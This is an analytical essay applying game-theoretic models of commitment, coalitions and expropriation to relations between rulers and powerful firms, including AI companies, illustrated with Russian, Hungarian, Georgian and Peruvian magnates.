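Singh and Reuel object to treating states and AI companies as rivals in a zero-sum contest. They describe four relationships instead. A state can strengthen or weaken a company, and a company can do either to a state. DeepSeek is their example of a company strengthening a state, because it censors its models as the government requires and its technology has gone into public services and surveillance. Their example of a company weakening a state is Meta, whose platforms carried Russian propaganda to American voters and dissent to Russian voters.

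The cases of VKontakte, Ant and Yandex mostly support the objection. Both sides lost something in Ant's case, since Ma gave up control and Beijing gave up a record listing. The 2009 golden share benefited both Yandex and the Kremlin, and the 2024 sale hurt both. VKontakte is harder to classify because Durov, its founder, lost his post, while the company later gained from the state's favour. Asking whether "the firm" won therefore makes little sense without asking who owned it at the time.

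But the objection concerns gains and losses rather than who decides, which is what dominance is about. Singh and Reuel define power broadly, as the ability to influence, constrain or enable what the other side does, so both sides can become more powerful at once. Weber's narrower definition applies when the two sides want incompatible things. Only one side could have its way on whether Ant's shares started trading on 5 November 2020, or whether Yandex's homepage showed unapproved news. In conflicts like these, the state nearly always prevailed. The main exception is Telegram between 2018 and 2020.

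Singh and Reuel also admit that their framework captures an action's first effects better than its later ones. A company that helps a government watch its citizens strengthens that government today, but the government may come to depend on the company's technology to stay in power. Chinese police departments could avoid such dependence as long as they had hundreds of firms to buy from. A ruler with only one or two capable suppliers could not replace them so easily.

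## Why can a ruler's promise to a business ally not be trusted?

A ruler with only one capable supplier would have good reason to treat it well for as long as he needed it. But the firm spends money on staff and machines years before they pay for themselves, so it would usually want a promise about later years as well, which raises the commitment problem. Boix and Svolik explain that a ruler can't solve this by appointing someone to enforce his word, because anyone able to make him divide the gains as agreed could also check the power that he and his allies want to monopolise. An executive who weakens the courts to expand his own power therefore weakens his allies' contracts as well as his opponents' rights.

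### A deal backed by the threat of rebellion

With no court to enforce a ruler's promises, his allies can punish him for cheating them only by deserting him together for a challenger. Boix and Svolik call this a rebellion, a term that for them includes coups and palace plots. The threat depends on how many allies would have to desert, and that number changes as the ruler grows stronger.

Suppose a government needs 60 per cent of a country's political power to survive. A ruler who holds 10 per cent recruits allies who hold another 50, which leaves 40 per cent outside the coalition. The outsiders need 20 points more to govern without him, so he falls if allies holding two-fifths of those 50 points join them. If his own share rises to 30 per cent, he needs only 30 points from allies, and two-thirds of that must defect to remove him. As his share approaches 40 per cent, he is safe unless nearly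 all his allies defect. By then they can no longer make him keep his promises, even if he has kept every promise so far.

Each ally also has to guess what the others will do. An ally who joins a failed rebellion is punished, and one who stands by a falling ruler gets nothing. In Boix and Svolik's model, an ally deserts when the challenger's offer is worth more than the sum of his present reward and the punishment for failure, multiplied by the fraction of allies who must desert for the rebellion to succeed. If the reward and the punishment are both worth 1, the offer must exceed 0.8 when two-fifths must desert and 1.33 when two-thirds must. An ally may therefore leave for less than he now earns if he thinks the ruler will fall, and a ruler can keep him loyal by raising either the reward or the punishment.

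Allies often can't tell whether a ruler is cheating them or the money has run out, and they can't sensibly threaten to rebel every bad year. An institution such as a council that sees the accounts removes that doubt. Mexico had more than fifty presidents in its first four decades of independence, about one every nine months. After its ruling party was founded in 1929, power passed peacefully to a new president every six years, though the country was still authoritarian.

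But a council can't restrain a ruler whom its members can no longer remove. Stalin left the formal rules of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership committee, almost unchanged after the purges of 1936–38, but he made the important decisions with four to eight people he chose, often late at night and without a record. When his health failed and he was often away from Moscow, his colleagues resumed regular meetings, holding 39 in 1950. Boix and Svolik take this as evidence that the balance of power, not the formal rules, had determined how the committee worked. By the same reasoning, the seats that many Chinese founders have held in state and party bodies may give them information and contacts, but a seat protects a founder only if he and others could act against a ruler who broke a promise.

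This model assumes that a ruler has many allies, none of whom matters much nationally. But magnates and major technology companies can matter individually, which gives a ruler a reason to treat some differently from others.

### One ruler and two magnates

*Dictators and oligarchs* (Guriev and Sonin, 2009) studies rulers' business allies, with Russia's magnates in mind. A magnate wants protection from other magnates and from the ruler himself, and the paper concludes that no ruler can credibly promise both.

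In the game, two magnates each choose between producing and rent-seeking. Rent-seeking means taking wealth from others, for instance by bribing judges, instead of creating it. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one magnate.

| His choice | If his rival produces | If his rival rent-seeks |
|---|---|---|
| Produce | 2 | 0 |
| Rent-seek | 4 | 1 |

Each rival gets more from rent-seeking whatever the other does, so both choose it and get 1 each. If both produced, they would get 2 each. A ruler could lead them to produce by making rent-seeking less profitable than producing. If he spends 1 on this protection, the total after subtracting his spending rises from 2 to 3.

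Each period of the game has four steps:

1. If there is no ruler, the magnates choose one. Either magnate can remove a weak ruler alone, but only both together can remove a strong one.
2. The ruler or one of the magnates proposes a deal, which states whether the ruler will protect property and what each magnate will pay him.
3. The others accept or refuse. One magnate's refusal brings down a weak ruler, while a strong ruler survives it.
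4. The magnates produce or rent-seek. A ruler who is still in office carries out the deal.

In the game, a deal binds everyone for only one period. This creates the commitment problem, because a ruler's promise about next year's licence isn't binding.

A weak ruler would gain nothing by offering to protect property. Either magnate could remove him and prey on a rival who was still producing, which pays 4 instead of 2. To stop them, he would have to give each magnate 2 and spend another 1 on enforcement, and he has no income to pay for this. So he leaves property unprotected, and the magnates continue rent-seeking.

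A strong ruler can protect property because he needs the support of only one of the two magnates. With property protected, production brings in 4 units. The ruler spends 1 on enforcement, leaves one magnate with 1, takes everything from the other, and keeps 2. The magnate who lost everything can't remove him alone, and the favoured magnate has no reason to help because he would still get only 1 if the ruler fell.

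| Situation | Ruler | One magnate | Other magnate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak ruler | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Strong ruler proposes the deal | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| A magnate proposes the deal under a strong ruler | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The last row shows how the word "strong" can mislead. The ruler still protects property, but a magnate who makes the final offer can take all the proceeds, because the ruler would lose office if the talks failed.

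### Choosing a ruler they cannot replace

The magnates don't know in advance which of them a strong ruler will favour, and Guriev and Sonin assume that the ruler picks his victim at random. Let *a* be the probability that one of the magnates, rather than the ruler, makes the offer. Each magnate then expects (1 − *a*)/2 from the cases where the ruler makes the offer and 3*a*/2 from the cases where the magnate makes it himself, for a total of 1/2 + *a*. Under a weak ruler, each magnate gets 1 for certain, so the magnates prefer a strong ruler only if *a* is at least one half.

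If *a* is lower, the magnates choose the weak ruler and give up a third of what the three of them could have had. A strong ruler would like to prevent this by promising to treat both magnates well, but neither could hold him to the promise.

Guriev and Sonin (2007), in *Dictators and Oligarchs*, a September draft of the same article, give the condition for a game that goes on indefinitely. The magnates appoint a strong ruler if

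G ≥ ((1 − a)/a) × [r − K × d(1 − d)/(1 − d(1 − a))]

Here G is the net gain from protecting property (1 in the example) and r is what each magnate gets when both rent-seek (also 1). K is what each magnate pays to change rulers, and d is the value today of receiving 1 next period. If there is only one period, d is zero, the term with K disappears, and *a* must again be at least one half.

A strong ruler becomes more attractive when rulers are harder to change. With *a* at 0.4 and *d* at 0.9, the gain from protection has to reach 1.5 for a strong ruler to be preferable if *K* is 0, but only about 1.2 if *K* is 1. A ruler gives a magnate he needs no more than that magnate could get by removing him. When removal becomes harder, both magnates therefore lose under a weak ruler, but only the favoured one loses under a strong ruler, because the victim was already getting nothing.

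Appointing a strong ruler is very hard to undo. Suppose the magnates have appointed one and *a* then falls to 0.3. Each now expects 0.8 under him but would get 1 under a weak ruler, so both want him gone. The ruler expects 1.4, so he can pay one magnate an extra 0.5 to stay loyal. That magnate then gets 1.3, and the ruler keeps 0.9. The magnates appointed him because they couldn't trust each other, and that distrust also lets him stay in power. A weak ruler can't do this, because he would have to buy off both magnates and lacks the money.

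Cautious magnates may therefore start with a weak ruler even when a strong one would be better on average. Suppose *a* is one half, and production is equally likely to be worth 3 or 1.5. A strong ruler would give each magnate 1.5 in good times and 0.75 in bad, an average of 1.125. If changing rulers costs 0.1, the magnates can appoint a weak one and replace him only if times turn out to be good. Each then gets 1.4 in good times and 1 in bad, an average of 1.2.

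Real allies seldom have this choice. Guriev and Sonin measure a ruler's strength by the support he has independently of the magnates, and an elected leader has millions of voters of his own. A firm that backs him may think he is weak when he is already strong. He may even become what they call "very strong", meaning that all the magnates together couldn't remove him, as in a consolidated autocracy. They compare accepting such a ruler with accepting democracy, because in both cases the magnates give up power for good. Accepting him could still make sense for magnates with long-term investments to protect, if he could somehow commit himself not to take everything or if he might die, resign or grow weaker.

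It is less clear whether magnates are safer in larger groups. In a June 2007 draft, Guriev and Sonin argued that a larger group would be more likely to choose a weak ruler, because a strong ruler whom only all of them together could remove could seize the assets of everyone except one. By September they had reversed this conclusion. They now let the magnates choose a ruler whom any two of them could remove. He could seize the assets of only one magnate, so each magnate's risk shrank as the group grew. This protection depends on a few magnates being able and willing to remove the ruler together, so a crowded industry whose members never act together does not benefit from it.

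### A ruler, a firm and an army

Rulers have armed allies as well as rich ones. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) models a ruling group whose members can expel one another. Each member has a fixed amount of power, and any group with more than half of the total can expel the rest. Those who remain divide the gains in proportion to their power. No member can make a binding promise not to turn on a partner later.

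Give the ruler a power of 5, the firm 4 and the army 3. Any two of them can expel the third.

| Who joins forces | Whom they expel | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler and firm (9) | Army (3) | The ruler expels the firm |
| Ruler and army (8) | Firm (4) | The ruler expels the army |
| Firm and army (7) | Ruler (5) | The firm expels the army |

The weaker partner in each pair refuses to help expel the third member because it knows it would be expelled next. If the firm helped the ruler expel the army, the firm's share would rise from a third to four-ninths, but only until the ruler expelled the firm too. All three therefore stay in a self-enforcing coalition, a ruling group from which no winning subgroup can profitably and lastingly expel the rest.

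The firm is safe in this arrangement only because of the army. If the army splits or loses a war and drops out of the contest, the ruler has 5 against the firm's 4 and the firm falls, even though it is as rich and capable as before. The firm also falls if the army stays but the ruler's power rises to 8, because the firm and the army together have only 7 and he can rule alone.

These models favour the stronger side, whoever holds public office. If the firm's power rises from 4 to 6, the ruler, army and firm still stay together, but the firm is now the strongest. If the army then disappears, the firm expels the ruler. If the firm's power reaches 9, it doesn't need either partner.

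Being the strongest member isn't always safe either. Acemoglu and colleagues give an example with four members whose powers are 3, 4, 5 and 10. The strongest could defeat any two of the others, so none of them wants to be left in a group of three with him. The other three have a combined power of 12, enough to beat his 10, and would be stable on their own, so they expel him. A member might therefore want to give up some of his weapons so that others would accept him as a partner.

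Such coalitions are also fragile because adding or removing a single member upsets them. Suppose a second firm with a power of 2 joins the ruler, the firm and the army. The army and the two firms now have 9 against the ruler's 5, so they could throw the ruler out even though no one's own power has changed. None of the three could safely be thrown out afterwards. The first firm's share would rise from two-sevenths to four-ninths, more than it could keep in any other stable group.

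### What the calculations leave out

Nobody can measure power on a single scale like this. Acemoglu and colleagues also treat an organised group as one person if its members have settled their own disagreements. VKontakte's owners had not settled theirs, so a firm assigned a power of 4 may in practice be several people who each have less power.

Even when each side's power is known, the stronger side sometimes loses. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) keeps the three-member contest but makes its outcome uncertain. An attacker's chance of winning is its power raised to some exponent, divided by the sum of both sides' powers raised to the same exponent. A higher exponent makes the stronger side more likely to win.

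With powers of 5, 4 and 3 and an exponent of 2, the firm's decision changes, because it now gains on average by helping the ruler against the army. Together they win 90 per cent of the time. The ruler then attacks the firm, as both expected, because the army is no longer there to protect it. The firm wins that fight 39 per cent of the time. Overall, it has a 35 per cent chance of taking everything, compared with the certain third it had in peace, but most of the time it is destroyed.

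An owner might not take that gamble. In the model, a 35 per cent chance of everything is better than a guaranteed third, but someone who risks prison or death if he loses would probably want much better odds.

Polborn and Polborn also let one member attack without first agreeing on a partner. If the exponent is 4, the firm will no longer help the ruler against the army, and no pair will form by agreement. But suppose the firm attacks the ruler on its own. If the army stays out, it will probably have to face the ruler next, and its chance of surviving to the end is about 15 per cent. Joining the firm raises that chance to 19 per cent, so the army joins, and the firm ends up with everything about 60 per cent of the time. The same division of power kept the peace in the earlier model, so the trio's stability there depended heavily on the assumption that conflict starts only by agreement. Polborn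 and Polborn find that for most exponents no division of power among three members is stable.

Stalin's rise fits their version better than the original. After Lenin died in 1924, Stalin allied himself with Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky. He then turned on both with the help of Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, and removed those three from the Politburo in 1929 and 1930. If they had all been certain this would happen, the weaker partners should have refused to join him. Perhaps they were short-sighted, or perhaps they knew the risk and thought they could win. Few observers in 1924 would have named Stalin as the strongest member, so his partners may also have misjudged who was weaker.

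None of these models includes courts. Even a modest legal obstacle may protect one ally while exposing another. Acemoglu and colleagues allow the share of power needed for an expulsion to be raised, which can stand in for such an obstacle. If an expulsion takes more than 60 per cent, the ruler can no longer expel the firm once the army has gone, because he has only 56 per cent of the power that he and the firm hold together. The ruler and the firm can then trust each other, so they can safely expel the army.

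A ruler also relies on soldiers, police and other officials to carry out repression, and Dragu and Polborn (2013) argue that this dependence can lead a government to respect legal limits. If officials doubt that an order to seize a company is lawful and fear being punished for it later, some may refuse, and the ruler may decide not to give it. That would give a firm some protection even without a powerful court, but less if the ruler could replace the officials with machines. It would do little against autocratic legalism, because officials would then have a real rule to follow.

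Guriev and Sonin deliberately leave out several important things that can make a promise more believable. They assume that rulers don't care about their reputations, that no outsider can enforce a deal, and that neither side has investments the other could hold hostage. But a ruler who wants ten more companies to invest has a reason not to rob the first one, and Beijing's softer tone towards private business after its crackdown suggests that reputation matters to some extent. Reputation gives a firm little protection, however, if the ruler can persuade other investors that its owner was a special case.

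The losers in these contests also disappear without taking anything with them, unlike Pavel Durov and Arkady Volozh. With the army gone, the ruler would get five-ninths of the gains by sharing them with the firm and all of them by expelling it. But if the expulsion destroyed more than four-ninths of the total, because the engineers left or the systems stopped working, he would do better to share. So a firm weaker than the ruler can be safe as long as he can't keep most of what it produces once it is gone. The protection lasts only until he finds another supplier or learns to run the systems himself.

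### When the ruler is still gaining strength

An aggrandizing executive is by definition becoming more powerful, so fixed numbers describe his power poorly. Svolik argues in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* that a dictator can use his position to gain power at his allies' expense, and that the allies may threaten a coup to deter him. An ally who expects to be weaker later has a reason to fight now.

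Suppose a ruler and a firm have gains of 1 a year to divide for ten years. The firm has a 50 per cent chance of winning a fight today, but only 20 per cent from next year. If a fight costs the firm 1, it can expect 4 from fighting today. If it waits, the ruler can give it at most 1 this year. Over the next nine years he has no reason to pay it more than the 0.2 a year it could expect to win by force, so waiting is worth at most 2.8. Both would be better off if they avoided the fight and the firm got a larger share in later years. The ruler would gladly promise this, but by then the firm would be too weak to make him pay.

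*Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo 2023) describes a ruler who can choose how far to increase his power when his opponents cannot threaten him. These chances become more frequent as he grows stronger. Geography, military technology and other circumstances limit how strong he can become.

Luo finds that the two sides can't share power if that limit is very high or very low. In between, they can keep the peace by treating some lower level of power as the most the ruler may have. He doesn't exceed it because his opponents would fight if he did. No court sets this level, and several levels could work equally well.

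When the ruler can't become very strong, sharing fails, probably because a small increase in his power isn't worth a war, which makes his opponents' threat hard to believe. If he could become stronger, he might be easier to restrain, because his opponents would have more to fear and be more likely to carry out their threat. A firm faces a similar problem when its ally takes control of one court, then one regulator, then one newspaper. Each step may be too small to justify breaking with him, but together they leave the firm with nothing to threaten him with.

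Giving allies real power early, such as command of troops or control over something the ruler needs, doesn't reliably solve the commitment problem. Paine shows that the power that lets an ally punish a broken promise also makes him a more dangerous rival, so the ruler may refuse to share it. Research on actual regimes is similarly divided. According to Luo, the survey by Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) contrasts studies of authoritarian stability, which tend to find that sharing power helps a regime survive, with studies of civil conflict, which tend to treat it as a danger to the ruler.

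In Luo's model, a ruler and a firm that could have shared power may still fail to agree on a line, unless the limit on the ruler's power is fairly low. If the firm expects the ruler to seize whatever he can, it has reason to strike first. If the ruler expects the firm to strike, he has no reason to hold back. Both expectations then prove correct, even though the two sides could have kept the peace if both had expected it.

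## How have business allies fared after helping a ruler to power?

The disputes over VKontakte, Ant and Yandex are weak evidence about what happens to a ruler's business allies. These cases became famous because the state punished the owners, so they leave out firms that obeyed and prospered. Also, neither Vladimir Putin nor Xi Jinping owed his office to Pavel Durov, Jack Ma or Arkady Volozh, and a leader may treat someone who financed his rise differently from someone who merely did well under his rule.

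The missing firms could bias the evidence in either direction. If most allies never quarrel with the ruler, a few famous defeats make an alliance look more dangerous than it is. But some owners probably give up shares or change their news coverage after a private conversation, and nobody records those defeats. To learn how often allies lose, a researcher would need to list them on the day the ruler takes office and follow them all, including the obedient ones. *Reshuffles or Dismissals?* (Baturo and Olar, 2026) does something like this for officials. It uses records of autocratic cabinets from 1967 to 2020 and finds that the median dictatorship dismissed about one in seven of its top officials each year.

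Business owners don't appear in cabinet lists, but four magnates are closer comparisons than the technology founders because each had used his money to influence who governed. These magnates are also known for what happened to them, so their cases can show how rulers discard allies but not how often.

### The television owner who backed Putin

Boris Berezovsky made his first fortune selling cars and later had interests in oil, but he was politically valuable because of television. He controlled 49 per cent of ORT, the channel with the widest reach in Russia, and in practice he controlled its news. In the autumn of 1999 ORT attacked the two politicians who seemed most likely to succeed President Boris Yeltsin and promoted a new party that supported Putin, then prime minister. Putin became acting president on 31 December and won the election in March 2000.

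By May Berezovsky was publicly opposing Putin's plan to weaken regional governors. In August ORT criticised the government's slow response to the sinking of the submarine Kursk. Berezovsky said Putin's chief of staff then told him to give up his ORT shares or go to prison. He left Russia that autumn and sold the shares to his associate Roman Abramovich for about $150 million. In 2001 Abramovich paid him another $1.3 billion to end his claims on the oil company Sibneft. Britain granted him asylum in 2003.

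Berezovsky later sued Abramovich in London for more than $5 billion, arguing that threats had made him sell too cheaply. In 2012 the judge rejected his claim and found him an unreliable witness, which is a reason to treat his account of the ultimatum with some caution too. He had lost much of his fortune by the time he died in 2013.

Berezovsky's support for Putin seems to have been worth little, since his rival Vladimir Gusinsky fared much the same after his channel, NTV, favoured Putin's opponents in 1999. Police arrested Gusinsky in June 2000, he left the country, and the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV the next April. Within about a year of Putin's election, both owners were abroad and had lost their stations.

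Berezovsky probably overestimated his part in Putin's rise. Yeltsin chose Putin, and the war in Chechnya made Putin popular. In Guriev and Sonin's terms, Berezovsky mistook a strong ruler for a weak one.

### Yukos and the bargain of 2000

Mikhail Khodorkovsky, now an exiled critic of the Kremlin, was a banker who acquired the oil company Yukos from the state in the mid-1990s for a little over $300 million. He helped finance Yeltsin's re-election in 1996 but was not an important backer of Putin. In July 2000 Putin met the country's leading businessmen, who by most accounts left with an unwritten agreement that they could keep what they had acquired in the 1990s if they stayed out of politics.

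Khodorkovsky funded opposition parties, complained to Putin about official corruption at a televised meeting in February 2003, and negotiated to sell a large stake in Yukos to an American oil company. Armed officers arrested him that October. The tax authorities then claimed more than $20 billion from Yukos. In December 2004 the state auctioned Yukos's main production unit to an unknown company, which the state oil company Rosneft bought within days. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in custody before Putin pardoned him in 2013.

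Courts have disagreed about the motive. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights declined to find that the prosecution was political, a finding for which it required direct proof. Three years later an arbitration tribunal in The Hague concluded that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets, not to collect tax. It awarded the majority shareholders $50 billion, which Russia has refused to pay.

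The comparison with Sibneft supports the tribunal and suggests that the Yukos case was political discipline. Sibneft had used similar regional tax breaks, but its owner, Abramovich, stayed loyal and served as governor of a remote province. In 2005 Gazprom paid $13.1 billion for control of Sibneft. The state ended up owning most of both businesses, but Yukos's owner went to prison while Abramovich became much richer.

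### Orbán's treasurer

Lajos Simicska had a better claim than either Russian to have brought his country's leader, Viktor Orbán, to power. He was a school friend of Orbán who managed the finances of Orbán's party, Fidesz, for years and built up newspapers, a television channel and billboards that supported it. After Fidesz returned to power in 2010, Simicska's construction company, Közgép, won large public contracts.

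By most accounts, after winning again in 2014, Orbán began removing Simicska's people from the ministries that awarded those contracts. Simicska also objected to a planned tax on advertising and to Orbán's friendliness towards Russia. In February 2015 several senior editors at his outlets resigned, and he responded by publicly calling Orbán an obscene name. Közgép stopped getting public work, state advertisers left his media, and the outlets turned against the government.

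Simicska held out against Orbán for three years and supported the opposition party Jobbik in the 2018 election, which Fidesz won easily. Two days later his company announced the closure of Magyar Nemzet, his main newspaper, and that summer he sold his businesses to a long-standing partner. His television channel was supporting the government again within weeks. Much of Simicska's income had depended on the state, and Orbán could redirect it, so the government didn't have to arrest him or pass a law transferring his property.

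### The magnate who chose prime ministers

Bidzina Ivanishvili made his money in Russian banking and metals before returning to Georgia. In 2012 Forbes put his fortune at $6.4 billion, about two-fifths of the country's annual output. The coalition he founded, Georgian Dream, won the election that October, even though the outgoing government had stripped him of his citizenship a year earlier.

Ivanishvili served as prime minister for about a year and then handed the job to Irakli Garibashvili, a former employee. Two later prime ministers, Giorgi Kvirikashvili and Giorgi Gakharia, resigned after disagreements with the party leadership. Garibashvili returned to office in 2021 and left in 2024. In January 2026, under a plea deal, a Tbilisi court sentenced him to five years in prison for money laundering. Ivanishvili holds no government post but remains the party's honorary chairman.

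Ivanishvili is the clearest case of a business owner dominating the politicians he helped to power. He created his own party and chose leaders who had little support of their own, rather than making himself indispensable to an existing ruler. Georgia's prime ministers depended largely on him, whereas Putin had the security services and millions of voters behind him, and Orbán had a national party. Ivanishvili's fortune was also enormous compared with the Georgian economy.

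| Question | Berezovsky | Khodorkovsky | Simicska | Ivanishvili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the terms? | The Kremlin | Prosecutors and tax officials | Orbán's government, through contracts and advertising | Ivanishvili |
| Could he refuse? | Only from abroad | At the cost of ten years in prison | For three years, at great expense | Yes, inside Georgia |
| What did he keep? | His freedom and, at first, over $1 billion | Some money, and freedom abroad after 2013 | His freedom and the undisclosed sale price | His party and most of his wealth, though the United States sanctioned him in 2024 |
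| What did the ruler pay? | Very little | Frightened investors and an unpaid $50 billion award | Three years of hostile coverage | Prime ministers lost their posts |
| Did the result last? | Yes | Yes | Until Orbán lost office in 2026 | So far |

### What happened to Orbán's loyal owners?

Lőrinc Mészáros, a former gas fitter and mayor of Orbán's home village, succeeded Simicska as Hungary's favoured contractor. In 2022 private equity funds linked to him and another contractor, László Szíjj, won a 35-year concession to run motorways, according to Portfolio's *Hungary announces winner of 35-year motorway concession* (2022). Mészáros became the richest person in the country and, unlike Simicska, never fell out with Orbán.

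Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar, who had promised to recover public money from businessmen close to Fidesz. Within weeks, Gyula Balásy offered to give the state his companies, which had run several of Orbán's publicity campaigns. He said such work belonged in the public sector and denied doing anything illegal, according to Statement's *Orban-Linked Media Mogul Offers Companies to Hungarian State* (2026).

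Mészáros lost less at first. In August a fund associated with him repaid nearly 2.3 billion forints (€6.3 million) after an investigation into road tolls, according to XpatLoop's *Private Fund Associated with Hungarian Oligarch Returns Billions to Central Budget* (2026). Orbán's government had spent 64.5 billion forints shortly before the election on three toll companies, two of which belonged to the fund. The repayment was about 0.14 per cent of Mészáros's wealth, based on figures in Novinky's *Orbánův oligarcha Lőrinc Mészáros musel vrátit státu 150 milionů* (2026).

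At a company family day in September, Mészáros offered to cooperate with the new government to protect large Hungarian-owned businesses and said he had laid nobody off since the election, according to Portfolio's *Végre elárulta Mészáros Lőrinc, mi lesz hatalmas cégbirodalmával a Fidesz veresége után* (2026). But the newspaper columnist Zoltán Batka, in *Oligarchák a szorítóban* (2026), described the speech as a threat to bring down the economy if the state stopped financing Mészáros's companies.

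The government cancelled the motorway concession soon afterwards, which Batka says will cost the holders 20 billion forints a year. He concedes that the timing may be a coincidence, and the holders can sue. But the size of Mészáros's companies evidently did not protect the contract, which should have run until 2057 and lasted little more than four years.

Some companies had tried to secure their income before the vote. A month before the election, the defence ministry signed a 1.3 trillion forint (€3.6 billion) agreement with the technology group 4iG that was to run for more than nine years, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungary's Orban government sealed mega defence contract with 4iG ahead of election* (2026). Such a contract protects a firm only if the next government honours it or a court enforces it. The builder Bayer Construct sought bankruptcy protection after the new government withdrew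 from an €870 million office deal and demanded its money back. The company insists the deal is valid, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian construction giant files for bankruptcy protection*.

By June, investors had begun to mark down shares in the banks belonging to Mészáros and to Orbán's son-in-law, István Tiborcz, as Gyenis (2026) reported in *Tőkéstárs vagy tettestárs?*. Magyar announced in August that the state had already recovered assets worth about a trillion forints, according to Népszava's *Magyar Péter* (2026). The figure is a politician's claim about his own success, made before his new asset recovery office had properly started work. Portfolio's *Harmadszorra fut neki az ország az elszámoltatásnak* (2026) notes that governments that took power in 1990 and 2010 also promised a reckoning and failed to deliver what the public expected.

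The campaign has since reached people close to Orbán. Police detained two of his former ministers in September, and Fidesz called the detentions political revenge, according to Euronews' *Magyar's 'Operation Purge' takes shape with high level detentions* (2026). By December investigators had found more than €20 million buried in a forest and were pursuing Orbán's brother, according to Euronews' *'Nobody is immune' warns Hungary's asset recovery boss* (2026).

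Loyalty protected these owners from Orbán while he governed, but it exposed them to his successor. An owner who gets most of his income from one ruler depends on that ruler staying in power as well as on his goodwill. Simicska's break with Orbán in 2015 has so far turned out worse than Mészáros's loyalty, but Mészáros may still lose more.

### When a personal ruler goes

Evidence from dictatorships suggests that a change of leader is dangerous for owners elsewhere too. Liptrot's *Personalist Property* (2023), a draft paper, examines whether governments' seizures of foreign investments between 1950 and 2010 were more common under personalist leaders, whose own supporters cannot restrain them. It measures personal rule by combining eight yes-or-no facts about the balance of power between a leader and his supporters.

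Personalist leaders were neither more nor less likely than other leaders to seize foreign property. When a leader scored one standard deviation higher on personal rule, the yearly probability of expropriation differed by no more than about two percentage points. Two effects may cancel out. Fewer people can stop a personalist leader from taking a company, but he also expects to stay in power longer and often collects part of the company's income himself, so he loses more by scaring investors away.

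Liptrot estimates that the probability of expropriation rose by 10.8 to 15.6 per cent after a personalist leader's departure. Since the models are linear, this presumably means percentage points, which would be a large increase for such a rare event. The probability showed no similar rise after the departure of leaders whom parties or royal families had restrained. Leaders often fall during economic crises, which might themselves cause a government to seize companies, so Liptrot used 86 changes of leader that followed an illness or accident, which should have little to do with the economy.

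One reason may be that a new ruler's supporters want their rewards at once, because he has no record of keeping promises. Another is that the old ruler's friends lose their protection. Heydar Aliyev, the president of Azerbaijan, died in 2003, and his son Ilham succeeded him. In 2005 the authorities jailed the economy minister, Farhad Aliyev, who was no relation, and his brother, who was a partner in an aluminium venture with a foreign company, Fondel. The state took over the venture, and Fondel lost $57 million. Officials said Fondel had not invested enough, but the brother's arrest that same month suggests otherwise.

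These results concern foreign investors, who can appeal to their own governments or to international arbitrators. Domestic owners usually lack these options and are more likely to have taken sides. They may well face more risk at a succession, but the data do not cover them.

### Backers and the old elite

A new ruler has to decide whose property to protect. Two groups with property at stake are the launching organisation, which put him in power (such as an army, party or circle of backers), and the pre-existing elite, who did well under the previous government. Albertus and Menaldo (2012), in *If You're Against Them You're With Us*, studied large seizures of land, natural resources and banks by Latin American dictators from 1950 to 2002. They found that the seizures helped dictators stay in office, came early in their rule and mostly hit the pre-existing elite.

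Their explanation is that a dictator can prove his loyalty to his backers by expropriating the old elite. A dictator who has just overthrown his predecessor has shown that he is capable of betrayal, so his backers have reason to worry that the old elite could pay him to drop them. If he ruins the old elite, he can no longer turn to it for support, and his backers can see that he needs them.

An appendix to the article, *A Signaling Model of Autocratic Expropriation*, models this as a game. Suppose the old elite owns property worth 100, and any ruler will take 40 of it for himself. If he expropriates the elite, the remaining 60 goes to his backers. If he spares the elite, a disloyal ruler gives his backers nothing. The backers can attempt a coup that costs them 30 and succeeds half the time. Expropriation costs a loyal ruler 10 and a disloyal one 25, because the disloyal ruler wanted to keep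 the old elite in reserve. The table gives each ruler's expected payoff.

| Ruler | If he expropriates the old elite | If he spares them |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal to his backers | 30 | 10 |
| Disloyal | 15 | 20 |

The loyal ruler expropriates the elite, and his backers leave him alone because they get 60, more than a coup would bring them. The disloyal ruler does better by sparing the elite and risking a coup, so the backers can tell the two apart by what they do. But if a coup would succeed 70 per cent of the time, the disloyal ruler can expect only 12 from sparing the elite, so he expropriates too. His backers can then infer from the seizure only that he is afraid of them.

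Peru is the best-documented example. Albertus (2015), in *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy*, examined about 15,000 properties that Peru's military governments expropriated between 1968 and 1980, covering 45 per cent of all agricultural land. General Juan Velasco had taken power with a group of colonels, most from poor provincial families. Before the expropriations, the largest 1 per cent of landowners held 80 per cent of private land.

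Peru's military rulers took the largest estates and gave them mainly to the labourers who already worked there, because they could have organised resistance. The poorest, including landless workers and indigenous communities, got little. The army doubled in size, and its budget grew more than fivefold. Velasco ruled for seven years and his successor for five, when most Latin American autocrats lasted less than two years.

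Peru's landowners had good reason to think the army was on their side, since it had protected their estates for decades and they had called on it to overthrow elected governments they disliked. But they had also controlled its budget and used their newspapers to put pressure on military rulers. The officers who launched Velasco's government saw them as people who had manipulated the army, not as partners. Albertus expects expropriation to be unlikely where a dictator's backers come from the economic elite, as under Augusto Pinochet in Chile, because it would ruin his only supporters.

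Dictators who were already secure may have found it easier to seize property, in which case expropriation did not cause their survival. The early timing of the seizures is some evidence against this, since new rulers are usually the least secure. The case of Peru can't settle the question, because Velasco may have lasted for other reasons.

### Which of the two is a business ally?

Yukos fits the theory reasonably well. Khodorkovsky had become rich under Yeltsin, and his main oil fields went to Rosneft, whose chairman, Igor Sechin, had worked for Putin since the 1990s. But the seizure came more than three years after Putin's election, later than the theory predicts. In Hungary, owners who had been insiders under Orbán, such as Mészáros, became part of the old elite when the government changed. The new government was elected, though, and has mostly used contracts and prosecutors against them.

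Berezovsky and Simicska are harder to explain, because both had helped to launch the leaders who later broke their power, and Simicska had worked for Orbán since the early 1990s. In the signalling game, however, the ruler rewards his backers because they can still overthrow him, not out of gratitude for past help. Velasco's colonels posed that threat because they had troops. Simicska had newspapers and billboards, which mattered less once Orbán had public money and other friendly owners.

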